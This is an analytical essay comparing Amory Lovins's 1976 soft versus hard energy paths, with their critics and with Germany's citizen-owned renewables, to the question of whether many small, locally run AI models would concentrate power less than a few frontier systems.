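# Distributed AI and the Soft Energy Path: Would Many Small Systems Concentrate Power Less Than a Few Large Ones?

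## What did Lovins claim about energy, and what would the same claim say about AI?

In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins coined the terms "soft energy path", for a system that relies on efficient use and many small renewable sources, and "hard energy path", for one that relies on a few large power stations and fuel plants under central management. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), in the October issue of *Foreign Affairs*, compared them as two courses that the United States could follow over the next fifty years. Much of the comparison concerned cost and fuel, but part of it concerned politics, because Lovins believed that the size and layout of an energy system affect how free its users can be.

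Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar choice of scale. A few companies train the most capable systems and run them in very large data centres, while anyone with a decent laptop can download a smaller system and run it at home. Would power be less concentrated if more AI ran on people's own computers? Lovins asked a similar question about electricity, and his answer can now be checked against fifty years of energy history.

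### The two paths

The hard path extended the official thinking of the day into the future. Lovins assembled it from projections by federal agencies, Exxon and the electric utilities' trade body. On this path, the United States would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines by 2000. President Ford's energy programme for 1976 to 1985 would alone cost more than $1 trillion, three-quarters of it for electrification.

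The soft path would first cut waste, using insulation, better engines and reused industrial heat to roughly double the useful work from each unit of energy by shortly after 2000. Meanwhile, small renewable sources would grow to meet virtually all energy needs by 2025, with cleaner ways of burning coal supplying energy during the transition. Lovins sketched a total demand of about 95 quadrillion British thermal units for 2000, compared with 130 to 170 in most official projections.

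He called the technologies of this path "soft" to suggest something flexible and resilient, and defined them by five features:

- They run on renewable flows, such as sun, wind and vegetation, that are there whether anyone uses them or not.
- They are diverse. The total supply adds up from very many modest contributions, each suited to particular circumstances.
- They are easy to understand and to use without esoteric skills, however clever the engineering.
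- They match the need in scale and location, so that a house gets its heat from a collector on the roof and a neighbourhood from a shared tank of hot water.
- They match the need in energy quality.

Energy quality is the range of work that a form of energy can do. Electricity ranks high because it can drive a motor or light a lamp, while lukewarm water ranks low. A power station burns about three units of fuel to make one unit of electricity and loses the other two as waste heat, so electricity is worth its price only for tasks that need it. Lovins wrote that warming a room with a nuclear reaction was "like cutting butter with a chainsaw". By his count, tasks that needed electricity made up about 8% of American energy use. Heat made up 58%, roughly half of it below the boiling point of water.

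Lovins distinguished the two paths by "the technical and sociopolitical structure of the energy system", not by the amount of energy, so a renewable source can be hard. "Not all solar technologies are soft," he wrote of plans to make electricity from huge collectors in the desert or from satellites, and he ruled out nuclear fusion on the same ground. A soft system could serve more than one household, and he thought villages and urban neighbourhoods were a very good scale for solar heating. He also held that nuclear power would still be unattractive even if it were clean, safe and cheap, because of the kind of energy economy it would lock the country into.

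Lovins's political claim is cautious. He wrote that both paths bring significant social change, but that the changes a hard path needs are "apt to be" less pleasant, less plausible, "less compatible with social diversity and personal freedom of choice" and less in keeping with traditional values than the changes that could make a soft path work. The claim is comparative, and "apt to be" limits it to a tendency. Lovins granted that a government could impose a soft path by force, but he thought that doing so would show "a major failure of imagination", because tax incentives and education could get the same roofs insulated. His argument connects the size of a power station to the freedom of its customers through capital, central management, remote experts and fragile grids, and any one of those links might not hold even if the others do.

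### The AI terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against huge quantities of text and other data. Inference is running the finished model. Training a leading model is a single enormous job, whereas inference is a stream of small jobs that lasts as long as people use the model. Both use compute, the computing capacity available for AI, which analysts often measure in H100 equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

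A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Its users normally reach it over the internet and never hold the weights, so the developer can change it, raise its price or shut a user out. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, modify and keep the model. A small local model can run on its user's own laptop, phone or office server. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in August 2025 that the online repository Hugging Face held over 1.9 million models that people could download for free and run locally. By then, consumer laptops had been able for some months to run models as powerful as GPT-4, a 2023 frontier system that cost about $100 million.

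Some open-weight models need a rack of data-centre chips, so a university or a city government could run them but a household could not. Distributed deployment includes these models as well as small ones. It means that many separate holders run AI, mostly small models, on machines that they own or control locally.

### Has anyone made the comparison?

Lovins has written about AI, but on another subject. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warned that American utilities might overbuild by hundreds of billions of dollars to supply data centres that never open or never pay. He argues that nobody can forecast the demand. The energy that AI needs for a given task falls by about 75% a year on his estimate, forecasters rarely know when a model will move from training to inference, which uses much less energy, and developers hedge by requesting power in several regions.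 He recalls that in 1999 the coal industry predicted that information technology would take half the nation's electricity by 2020, and the country built hundreds of power plants that it did not need.

Lovins's essay cites a small Microsoft model with two billion weights that fits into 400 megabytes of memory. He expects such "distributed solutions" to take business from giant data centres, and he treats that as a danger to investors. He comes closest to discussing AI companies' power over their users when he complains that Microsoft pushed AI features onto its Office subscribers in 2024, at a higher price and with little or no notice. His remedy is also financial. He says developers should use bonds or insurance to back their promises to pay for new power supply.

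In *AI: Does not compute*, published in March 2026, Lovins and the former renewable energy developer Justin Locke also treat AI as a load on the grid. They object to more than 250 gigawatts of proposed gas-fired plants, mostly for speculative AI projects, and list smaller, leaner models among ten developments that could make a new data centre a bad investment. RMI, the energy institute that Lovins co-founded, took a similar approach when it marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1976 article. Its *The Road Not Yet Taken* discusses how to design computing and power systems to work together. Lovins himself has therefore applied the economic half of his old argument to AI, that big, slow, capital-intensive projects are a poor bet when demand is uncertain, but not the political half.

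No one else appears to have applied the soft path, by name, to the political structure of AI. The closest attempt comes from Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) starts from George Orwell's remark that tanks favour despotism because they are complex and expensive, while muskets are democratic. Stanley then borrows a contrast from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that nuclear power requires hierarchy and tight security, while solar power suits a decentralised society because people can install it on a small scale without much expertise or danger. In a later article in the series, *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley asks whether language models will turn out like nuclear power or like solar power.

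That is almost Lovins's question, though Stanley does not mention him. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to Stanley like a tank. By 2025 he was much less sure, and he proposed watching how costly training becomes, whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, and how healthy open-source research remains. He also accepts that design can override a technology's tendencies. Manufacturers have built copying machines that leave a traceable mark on every page, and a government could run solar power in an authoritarian way.

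Other writers make similar arguments from different starting points. Tech Policy Press' *AI Doesn't Need More Energy, It Needs Less Concentration of Power* links AI's electricity use to the industry's preference for ever-bigger models. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, draws on the history of computing. In the 1960s, computers were large machines that many on the left associated with the military. Hobbyists who wanted small, cheap ones set off the personal computer revolution. The essay argues that AI is moving the other way, because models become more intelligent with more compute, data and power, and so are concentrated in ever-larger data centres. The researcher fears that concentrated power could be the "default path" but denies that it is inevitable.

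The most direct objection comes from Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. It traces current calls for small, community-owned AI to the social critics Lewis Mumford, Ivan Illich and Murray Bookchin, and answers them with Alexis de Tocqueville, who saw that a community can be decentralised and still unfree. On this view, freedom depends much more on whether power must answer to more than one authority than on how large that power is. Lovins's claim survives the objection only if small scale makes power easier to hold to account, which needs evidence.

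### What "concentration of power" and "safer" mean

Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can decide matters for many others who cannot refuse, replace or check them. This definition already includes accountability, because it depends on what those others can do about a decision. It covers several situations that discussions of AI tend to treat as the same.

A company's market share is the mildest form of concentrated power. A firm that serves 80% of a market has little power in this sense unless its customers would find it hard to leave. Stanley gives the example of credit card companies, which can shut out businesses and journalists by refusing to process their payments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that people might come to need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations to take part in society.

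An economic lead can also widen without any further advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the possibility that AI makes growth super-exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, a 10% lead stays at 10%. But if each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the two start at 1.1 and 1.0, the larger reaches about 9.2 by the time the smaller reaches 5. The lead has grown to 83%, even though both economies follow the same growth rule.

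A state's control over its citizens does not depend on a monopoly in the AI market. A government could buy surveillance software from twenty competing vendors and know just as much about its citizens as if it had bought from one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that democratic governments have also increased their spending on AI surveillance.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but automated armies and bureaucracies might remove that need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers three groups that could exploit this: a foreign enemy that takes over the automated systems by cyber-attack, staff at the companies that build them, and leaders already in office who use them to stay there (a self-coup). A free local model on every laptop might weaken a company's hold on its customers without stopping any of these groups.

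"Safer" here means less likely to produce such concentration, not safer in every respect. The danger that somebody uses AI to kill very large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered disease, needs a separate measure, and an arrangement that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated access can give a few organisations too much authority, that wide diffusion makes dangerous capabilities harder to monitor, and that neither is automatically safe.

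In 1976, Lovins expected the soft path both to spread power and to curb nuclear proliferation. These goals did not conflict because a solar collector doesn't help anyone build a bomb. He observed that soft technologies are not "militarily useful", but the same cannot be said of every AI model that fits on a private machine.

### The claim for AI

Applied to AI, the claim is that, for the same amount of AI use, a society that relies mainly on many small systems in separate hands is less likely to end up with concentrated power than one that relies mainly on a few frontier systems.

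"The same amount of AI use" limits the comparison to structure, as Lovins did with energy. "In separate hands" excludes a company that runs its own model at a thousand sites, much as he excluded the solar plant in the desert. The claim would fail if the holders of small systems all depended on the same few suppliers, or if the owner of a frontier system could overpower everyone else, however many small systems they had. It might well be true of a company's power over its customers but false of the power to stage a coup.

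## How did Lovins get from large power stations to less freedom?

Lovins made his political case in about four pages near the end of the 1976 article. He ran its parts together, but it contains six steps:

1. Large energy projects need more capital than markets will supply, so the government diverts resources to them by compulsion, subsidises the industry and leaves a few firms in charge.
2. Large plants and mines have to go somewhere, so politically weak places bear the costs while other places get the energy.
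3. Only specialists can run the system, so its users depend on distant experts for something they cannot do without.
4. A few people can disable the system, so the government guards it like a fortress.
5. The industry absorbs a great deal of money and talent and exchanges staff with the government, so it gains a lasting influence over policy.
6. Nuclear fuel is toxic and can be made into bombs, so guarding it erodes civil liberties.

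### From capital to compulsion

Lovins compared energy sources by the investment needed to deliver the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day. In the 1960s, this was a few thousand dollars in 1976 money. He estimated about $10,000 for the new North Sea oilfields, $20,000 to $50,000 for liquid fuel or gas made from coal, and $200,000 to $300,000 for nuclear electricity. He calculated that President Ford's programme, which relied heavily on electricity, would absorb about three-quarters of the country's net private investment over ten years. Energy had recently taken a quarter, so the rest of the economy would lose two-thirds of the money it had been investing.

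Markets do not normally allow this. The electric utilities were already in a spiral. They raised prices to pay for new plants, customers cut back, revenue fell short, and the utilities had to borrow more on worse terms and raise prices again. Without help, they would have stopped building. Lovins expected the government to step in and take the skills, materials and sites from "whatever priorities are backed by the weakest constituencies". Taxpayers were already covering 20% of the cost of new power stations, and someone had seriously proposed legislation resembling wartime powers. Lovins foresaw bailouts, nationalisation and oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers), although supporters of the hard path sometimes called it a bastion of free enterprise.

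Hard and soft technologies differ in the size of the smallest useful purchase. A town can buy one wind turbine, see whether it needs another, and stop, but a half-finished reactor produces nothing, and some of the hard path's installations would each cost more than Harvard University's endowment. High cost per unit of energy cannot explain Lovins's argument alone, because some soft technologies were expensive too. A footnote in the same article puts solar heating at $50,000 to $60,000 per daily barrel and the wind turbines then on sale at up to $200,000 per daily barrel, about the same as nuclear power, though Lovins expected wind to improve a great deal.

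Even critics accepted part of this step. Simard (1978), in *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Path*, summarised the comments of three groups of consultants for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in work sponsored by the Energy Department's nuclear office. One group, the Energy Research Group, thought that Lovins had overestimated the cost of the hard path, especially of nuclear power, but agreed that the capital needs of the highest forecasts were "intractable". Those forecasts put US energy use above 150 quadrillion British thermal units a year by 2000, while the forecasts that the group collected averaged about 119. A second firm, Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, also accepted his point about the economic effects of such large, slow investments, but added that a rush to soft technologies would be expensive too, with wind electricity alone costing $520 billion. The argument that large capital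 needs lead to compulsion is therefore convincing for a crash programme of very large plants, but much less so for slow growth that utilities can finance themselves.

### Siting, experts and sabotage

Lovins wrote that centralised systems give their benefits to suburbanites and their social costs to "politically weaker rural agrarians". Companies would dig up the land of thousands of communities, increasingly in the arid West, to supply homes and factories elsewhere. A household with a solar collector lives with both the benefits and the drawbacks of its own choice. Rural people could resist, though, and Lovins observed that disputes over siting were already among the strongest constraints on new plants. For construction to continue, the central government would have to keep winning those disputes.

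His third step concerned who controls a technology, not how complicated it is. In the article he contrasted a neighbourhood technology, run by people the user knows, with one run by a "faraway, bureaucratized, technical elite" that has probably never heard of the user. Decisions about who gets how much energy, and at what price, also move to the centre. In *The Plowboy Interview*, published by Mother Earth News in 1977, he explained that a technology is understandable if its owner controls it, even if the owner could not build it or does not know what goes on inside it. His example was his pocket calculator, a very sophisticated device that he nonetheless controlled. Lovins did not want everything to be small, and thought it as silly to run a smelter on wind machines as to heat houses with fast breeder reactors.

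Fourth, Lovins believed that a single rifleman could probably black out a typical city, and that societies might respond with "stringent controls akin to a garrison state". During unrest, dissidents would see the grid as a target, and the government might put the electricity industry on a paramilitary footing, further out of reach of ordinary politics. He saw a related danger in plants that share a design. If one reactor fails in an unexpected way, the operators may have to shut down all the others like it as a precaution, and the government then has to choose between cutting off the country's power and running plants that may be unsafe.

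But a government can also respond to fragility with spare routes and local back-up instead of armed guards, and Lovins had written only that societies "may" be tempted by the harsher answer. He and his collaborator Hunter Lovins later worked on making energy systems less fragile. They told Eshman (1982), in *The Lovinses and the Soft-Energy Path*, that a few people could cut off three-quarters of the gas or oil supply to the eastern states for more than a year, in one evening and without leaving Louisiana. They had also identified about 20 design principles, many taken from biology, for an energy system that neither sabotage nor malfunction could turn off.

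### Influence, and the special case of plutonium

In the fifth step, an industry gains disproportionate influence over government without anyone having to be corrupt. Lovins wrote that people who work on a demanding technology come to link its commercial success with the public good, and that the work leaves them little time to study the alternatives. The money and talent already invested then give the industry its influence, often because staff move between the agencies that make policy and those that develop the technology. He thought the resulting distortion would last and be hard to correct politically. Simard's report is a mild example, since a nuclear office paid for the assessment of an argument against nuclear power. The reviewers might still be right, and they conceded several points to Lovins. The same step could occur outside the electricity industry, and a solar industry that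 grew rich enough could acquire the same kind of influence.

All of these steps could apply to a country with no nuclear reactors. Lovins discussed the "unique sociopolitical side-effects" of fission separately, after the other steps. His sketch of the hard path included perhaps 80 fast breeder reactors by 2000, each loaded with 2.5 tonnes of plutonium. Together they would hold 200 tonnes, and a bomb takes a few kilograms.

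On civil liberties, Lovins cited a 1975 legal study by Russell Ayres, which Winner (1980) describes more fully in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Widespread use of plutonium as a fuel would give thieves and terrorists more chances to steal it. To prevent theft, the authorities could subject nuclear workers and ordinary citizens to background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers. If some plutonium did go missing, Ayres thought, the case for "turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. Lovins added that waste that stays dangerous for a very long time needs guardians protected from social upheaval, which implies a rigid and hierarchical society around them. He also thought that where the hazards are disputed or unknowable, governments may be tempted to leave the decision to experts.

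This is the strongest of the six steps, because one theft could do so much harm that any responsible government would have to guard against it. It also has the least to do with scale, because a small reactor would need guards too and a very large solar plant would have no plutonium to steal. The third group of reviewers in Simard's report, from the University of California, Davis, suspected that dislike of nuclear power was behind much of Lovins's enthusiasm for soft technologies. They considered whether to give up nuclear power "fundamentally separable" from the general issues he raised, and his own text supports that view.

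### Can small systems do without large institutions?

The reviewers' political objections were mostly about the soft path. The Energy Research Group argued that a society needs some central authority to achieve equity and justice. It took this point from George Pickering and Margaret Maxey, two ethics professors who had contributed to *Soft vs hard energy paths* (1977), a collection of ten critical essays on Lovins's article.

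Lovins's own proposals partly bear them out. A householder must pay for a solar collector upfront, whereas a utility can borrow cheaply and spread the cost of a power station over 30 years. Lovins therefore suggested that utilities lend householders the money and recover it from their energy savings. By 1982, Hunter Lovins told Eshman, 40% of the country's generating capacity belonged to utilities that made such loans or were about to. Without such loans, the soft path would have favoured people with roofs and savings over tenants with neither. So a fair soft path needs at least one large institution, the lender. But a utility that finances a collector and lets the householder choose the equipment has less control over that household than one that supplies all its heat, so the objection weakens Lovins's claim but doesn't refute it.

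The same consultants held that local, small-scale institutions are as likely as multinational corporations to become impersonal and bureaucratic. Simard reports no evidence for this, but it is easy to imagine. A neighbourhood heating committee could treat people as badly as any utility. Its small size would limit how many people it could hurt, but a family whose house has only one hot-water pipe still could not switch to another supplier.

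The firm Donovan, Hamester and Rattien disputed Lovins's claim that soft technologies can match any settlement pattern. Solar heating needs stored heat for bad weather, and the storage is a large part of its cost. Households reach their peak demand at different times, so several can share one store and each pay less, but only if they live close together. District heating also becomes cheaper as density rises. The firm feared that such savings would push communities towards clustered housing that they might not otherwise want. This objection is awkward for Lovins because he favoured shared heating for neighbourhoods. It also means that users of small systems may have to decide together some matters that he described as individual choices.

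They would also have to spend time on them. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien warned that the soft path would oblige people to "get involved" in energy matters that did not interest them. Daniel Spreng and Alvin Weinberg developed the point in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 special issue of *Daedalus*, complaining that Lovins and other writers had paid too little attention to convenience. They imagined two dozen houses that get their heat and electricity from a shared gas-fired engine. The owners must either hire a maintenance man or take turns looking after it, and both require some organisation, perhaps a power subcommittee of the condominium board. Customers of a large utility need none of this. Spreng and Weinberg thought most people would rather improve their backhands or their piano playing than deal with an engine or with public policy.

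Lovins had no good answer to this in the 1976 article. He treated control over one's energy supply as a freedom, whereas Spreng and Weinberg pointed to another, the freedom not to think about it. Both are real, and many people will give up the first to get the second by hiring companies to run their small systems. Those companies could grow large.

### Who makes the solar heater?

According to Simard, the Energy Research Group expected the soft path to need a considerable manufacturing and distribution industry, particularly if it was to get the benefits of mass production. Lovins was counting on those benefits, since he listed the scope for mass production among the reasons soft systems would be cheap. Making his small devices affordable could therefore concentrate their manufacture in a few large factories.

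People on the left who shared his hopes for a decentralised society raised a similar objection. A community can make solar heaters more easily than reactors, but existing companies could make the heaters instead and sell them to the households that could afford them. Ownership and inequality would then stay as they were.

Six years after his essay, Winner illustrated the objection in *The Whale and the Reactor*. He imagined General Electric making solar devices, Sears selling them and local plumbers installing them, and thought this one of the more probable soft paths. Each household would produce its own heat instead of depending on a central supplier, but the economy would be as centralised as before. Cars had already followed this pattern in America, where millions of people decided for themselves when and where to drive, while three companies dominated production.

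"Decentralisation" is therefore too vague to settle anything, and Winner proposed asking which centres matter, how many there are, where they are, how much power each has, and how diverse and lively they are. Counting centres alone can mislead. Exxon had about 10% of the American petroleum market, but the oil industry was not decentralised, because most of Exxon's competitors were giants too. If no Chinese restaurant in Portland, Oregon, had more than 10% of the city's Chinese food trade, that trade probably would be decentralised, unless one person owned all the restaurants. Winner also recalled Joseph Hart, a professor of education who predicted in 1924 that electricity would decentralise society because it "subdivides to all the minutiae of life". Electricity did reach every room, but it came from central power stations whose owners became very powerful.

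When Eshman asked about the large corporations in 1982, Amory Lovins replied that soft technologies "do not lend themselves at all well to monopoly". Exxon had just pulled out of the New England market for solar collectors, which are roughly boxes with pipes in them, and its chairman had explained that the company could not make them any better than a couple of college students could. Lovins added that local firms could suit a collector to the local climate. In the same interview, however, he said that the list of companies making photovoltaic cells, the semiconductors that turn sunlight into electricity, looked like the Fortune 500, and Hunter Lovins reported that General Electric was now promoting solar collectors. They welcomed this as a sign that big business had seen sense. But it suggests that the harder a soft technology is to manufacture, the less well it resists monopoly.

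Another possible reply comes from Hunter Lovins, who said that a path includes habits and organisations as well as technologies. This helps to explain why a desert full of solar collectors might not be soft. But if "soft path" means small technologies together with democratic organisations, then it is democratic by definition, and no solar monopoly could count against the claim that it is democratic. Showing cause and effect requires describing the technology first and then asking what politics follows.

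### Requirement or compatibility

In his 1980 essay, Winner distinguished two claims that writers on technology often confuse. The stronger claim is that a technology requires a certain political arrangement, meaning that in practice it will not work without it. The weaker claim is that the technology is strongly compatible with that arrangement but could also work under another. He also asked whether the arrangement is internal to the technology, like the chain of command on a ship, or external, in the society around it.

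The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement. Because the bomb is so destructive, it must be controlled by a rigid chain of command, whatever kind of government owns it. This condition is internal to the system that controls the bomb, and democracies have lived with it, although Winner thought they had to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of public life. The claim about solar energy is weaker and concerns external conditions. Its advocates believed that solar energy suited a democratic society, but did not claim that it required one.

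Winner also gives an example of how the cost of a machine can concentrate an industry without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. Two researchers who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not intended this. The example supports Lovins's claim that expensive equipment leads to fewer owners, but it doesn't show that having fewer owners leaves everyone else less free.

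That last step is hard to establish for any technology. A large grid needs central co-ordination to work, much as nineteenth-century railways needed layers of managers, but this concerns how the electricity industry is organised internally, and Lovins's conclusion was about citizens. One possible connection is that people carry the habits of the firm into politics. Winner mentions a study of American business leaders who were impatient with "one man, one vote" and saw the corporation as a model for government, though he calls such findings far from conclusive. Lovins's own connections are the subsidies, the guards and the exchange of staff, and a government can increase or reduce all of these.

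Some of his allies went further. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power as the principal source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Winner stopped short of that, but he believed that advocates of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to think that better reactor designs could remove its social effects. He was less sure about renewable energy, writing that its social consequences would depend on both the hardware and the institutions that people built to deliver it. On this view, people cannot rely on a harmless technology to produce freedom, even though a dangerous one can make freedom harder to keep.

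The tendency that Lovins claimed still holds, but it is not a necessity. A society will find it harder to hold the operators of its energy system to account if the smallest useful plant is very expensive, if customers cannot leave, and if one failure harms many people at once. Small devices ease these problems where people use the energy, but may not ease them at the factory that makes the devices or the bank that finances them. Ghosn, in *The Soft Energy Controversy*, likewise credits Lovins with showing that energy choices are social and political, but doubts that choosing between hard and soft energy can by itself create a different kind of society.

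The Lovinses did not base their case on the effect on democracy either. Hunter Lovins called it "a separate, subsidiary argument" to the economic one.

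## Did decentralised energy spread power in practice?

The fifty years that Lovins wrote about have now passed. He offered the soft path as an illustration of what the United States could choose, not as a forecast, so events could not strictly prove it wrong, but they do show how much of it the country followed. Other countries that spread small energy devices faster show who gained control.

### The American path to 2025

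Lovins forecast that the United States would use about 95 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) of energy in 2000, which was nearly right. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), the highest annual total was 99 quads, in 2007. Energy use never grew enough to justify hundreds of new reactors, and the country has fewer than 100 reactors today. But Lovins also expected demand to decline gradually after 2000, and in 2025 it was still 96 quads.

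In Lovins's illustration, soft technologies met virtually all energy needs by 2025. Preliminary EIA figures show that renewables supplied 8.83 quads that year, or 9% of the total. EIA understates this share somewhat, because it counts all the fuel that a coal plant burns but only the electricity that a wind turbine delivers. Still, no change of method would bring the share near 100%.

Much of that 9% isn't soft by Lovins's definition either, since it includes large dams, ethanol refineries and wind farms that send power hundreds of miles. In 2024, according to official figures, small solar systems, mostly on roofs, generated roughly 85 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours), and utility-scale solar plants generated about 220. The small systems produced a little over a quarter of the country's solar electricity and about 0.3% of all the energy it used. Worldwide, the balance is more even.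 The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects rooftops and other distributed systems to provide roughly two-fifths of new solar capacity this decade.

American solar projects grew large partly because photovoltaic panels, rather than solar heating, became the dominant solar technology. In 1976 Lovins relied on solar heating, wind, and fuel made from farm and forest waste, and he listed cheap photovoltaic cells among the "exotic" methods that a solar economy could do without. The cost of solar panels has since fallen by 99.9%, according to RMI. Heat is expensive to move, so a heat collector belongs close to the bath or radiator. Electricity is cheaper to move, so photovoltaic panels can go in a desert, where one crew can install thousands of them at a lower cost per panel than on scattered roofs. These panels became the cheapest solar technology, and although they work at any scale, investors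 often chose to build the largest installations.

The United States therefore cannot test Lovins's political claim, because it took his advice on demand more than on supply.

### Who owns Germany's renewable energy?

Germany is a better test. According to *Gemeinsam gestalten und profitieren* (Wettingfeld and Brehm, 2025), a briefing for the Green-aligned Heinrich Böll Foundation, four companies (E.ON, EnBW, RWE and Vattenfall) generated most of the country's power for years after the electricity market opened in 1998. But groups of citizens had been building their own wind turbines since the 1980s.

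A law passed in 2000 guaranteed anyone who generated renewable electricity a fixed price for 20 years. Small owners flourished because the state had removed the price risk, so a household or village could borrow against an income it knew in advance.

In ownership surveys, "citizen energy" means the share of the resulting equipment held by private individuals and farmers, alone or in groups. The 2012 figure comes from the German Renewable Energies Agency, AEE, the 2016 figure from Clean Energy Wire's *Citizens’ participation in the Energiewende*, and the 2019 figure from Wettingfeld and Brehm. The last column is the product of the two before it.

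| Year | Renewable capacity (gigawatts) | Citizen share | Citizen-owned capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 73 | 47% | 34 |
| 2016 | 100 | 42% | 42 |
| 2019 | 118 | 40% | 48 |

The surveys differ in the technologies and kinds of ownership they include, so the trend is approximate, but citizens seem to have added a good deal of capacity while companies added more. The large established utilities missed most of this growth. By 2019, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall together held 5.8% of renewable capacity, even after RWE had taken over E.ON's renewable business. Project developers held 14.2%, and funds and banks 14.1%. Ownership of renewable generators in Germany is much less concentrated than ownership of the fossil and nuclear system was.

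But "citizens" is a broad category that includes farmers, who owned almost three-quarters of biogas plants in 2016, and homeowners with a suitable roof. Energy cooperatives were meant for everyone else. Each member has one vote, however much they invest, and the average minimum stake was €595. About 180,000 people had joined one by 2016, or roughly one German in 450. Pfeiffer (2026) cites earlier research that found that members were mostly male, highly educated and well paid.

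Owning a generator also doesn't make someone independent. The research institute Fraunhofer ISE calculated that German solar owners used 12.28 terawatt-hours of their own electricity in 2024, almost fifty times as much as in 2012 but still only 17% of solar generation. The other 83% went into the grid on terms the owners did not set.

### How developers won the citizens' auctions

In 2015, Germany began replacing fixed prices with auctions for larger plants. Developers bid the price they need, and the lowest bids win support. This favours large developers, because a village with one project loses everything it spent on planning if its bid fails, whereas a company with twenty projects can expect some to win.

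Parliament gave "citizen energy companies" special terms in the 2017 wind auctions to protect small bidders. Such a company needed at least ten private individuals as members. Residents of the district had to hold most of the votes, and nobody could hold more than 10%. The company could bid before it had an environmental permit, put down half the usual deposit and take two extra years to build. It also received the highest winning price instead of the price it had bid.

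Citizen companies won 93% of the awards in the first round, which suggested strong local ownership, but many had links to project developers. Grashof, Guss and colleagues (2019), in *Detailauswertung der ersten Ausschreibungsrunde für Windenergie an Land*, examined the 61 winning companies for the German Environment Agency, using public registers and interviews covering 40 of them. At least 46 of the 61 had links to another firm, such as a shared address or a manager on the firm's payroll, and in 36 cases that firm was a project developer. Two developers had worked on 20 winning bids, which made up 35.5% of all the capacity awarded. Thirty-one of the companies had entered the commercial register in the three months before the end of June 2017.

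Citizens could own a wind farm without controlling it under the usual legal form, the limited partnership, which 55 of the winners used. The citizens were limited partners, who put in money, while a separate company, the general partner, normally managed the business. Grashof and colleagues concluded that if a developer owned the general partner, it largely controlled the project, even though the citizens' votes satisfied the law.

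A link to a developer does not prove that the developer was in charge. Some of these relationships began before the auctions, and 26 of the 46 linked firms were small. The researchers also asked people in the industry whether citizens had gained or lost influence. Three thought citizens had gained influence, because developers now needed them to bid on the special terms, and five thought citizens had lost it.

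Weiler, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Entwicklung und Umsetzung eines Monitoringsystems zur Analyse der Akteursstruktur*, applied a stricter test, counting a project as open citizen energy only if the company was based in the region and let people join for less than €5,000. Almost 97% of successful bidders in 2017 had used the special terms, but open citizen energy won only about 3.5% of the capacity. Its share of onshore wind fell from at least 8% in 2010–2016 to 3% in 2018–2019. Among solar plants above 750 kilowatts, large companies' share rose from 16.6% before the auctions to 55.1% of the capacity awarded from 2017. The 16.6% figure is less certain because only about a third of the relevant plants had registered when the researchers collected their data.

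The special terms also encouraged large and optimistic bids. Lundberg (2019), in *Auctions for all*, found that citizen companies' projects were on average twice the size of other winners'. Over the three rounds of 2017, the highest winning price fell from 5.78 to 3.82 cents per kilowatt-hour. The economic research institute IfW Kiel warned that few wind farms could profit at such prices and judged that big developers had gained most from the rules. Parliament then required citizen companies to have a permit like other bidders, and in the next round they won only 19 of 83 awards. Citizen companies had built 188 of the first thousand or so turbines under the auction system by mid-2021, according to the wind energy agency FA Wind (2021).

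Auctions were only one cause of the decline. Germans founded 199 energy cooperatives in 2011 but only 27 in 2016, before the wind auctions began. Clean Energy Wire reports that researchers blamed a slump in new solar installations and a shift towards wind farms, which are usually limited partnerships. A modern wind turbine costs millions of euros, so the first step in Lovins's argument, that expensive equipment leads to fewer owners, can apply to renewable energy too.

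Germany has since tried another remedy, largely exempting citizen energy companies from the auctions. Uptake has been modest. Deutscher Bundestag's *Stärkung der Bürgerenergie* (2026), a government answer to questions from Green members of parliament, reports just over 40 wind turbines registered under the exemption since 2024. Even so, IÖW's *Bürgerenergie* (2025) estimates that 2,500 to 3,000 energy communities now run about one in fifteen of the country's turbines.

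### Who makes the equipment, and who can switch it off?

Most of these owners, large and small, buy their panels from China. The IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) found that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of manufacturing, from purified silicon to finished panels. A single factory made one in seven of the world's panels. This supports left-wing critics' warning to Lovins that soft technology could leave industrial ownership as concentrated as before.

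Dependence on a panel maker is milder than dependence on a fuel supplier, though. A country that loses its gas supply may go cold the same winter. If China stopped exporting panels, those already on the world's roofs would keep working for decades, because an ordinary panel has no connection to its maker. Buyers would lose the ability to add panels, and eventually to replace the ones they had.

Every solar system that feeds the grid needs an inverter, which converts the direct current from the panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. Modern inverters usually connect to the internet so that owners can check their output on a phone and the manufacturer can diagnose faults and update the software. The same connection can let the manufacturer change an inverter's settings or turn it off.

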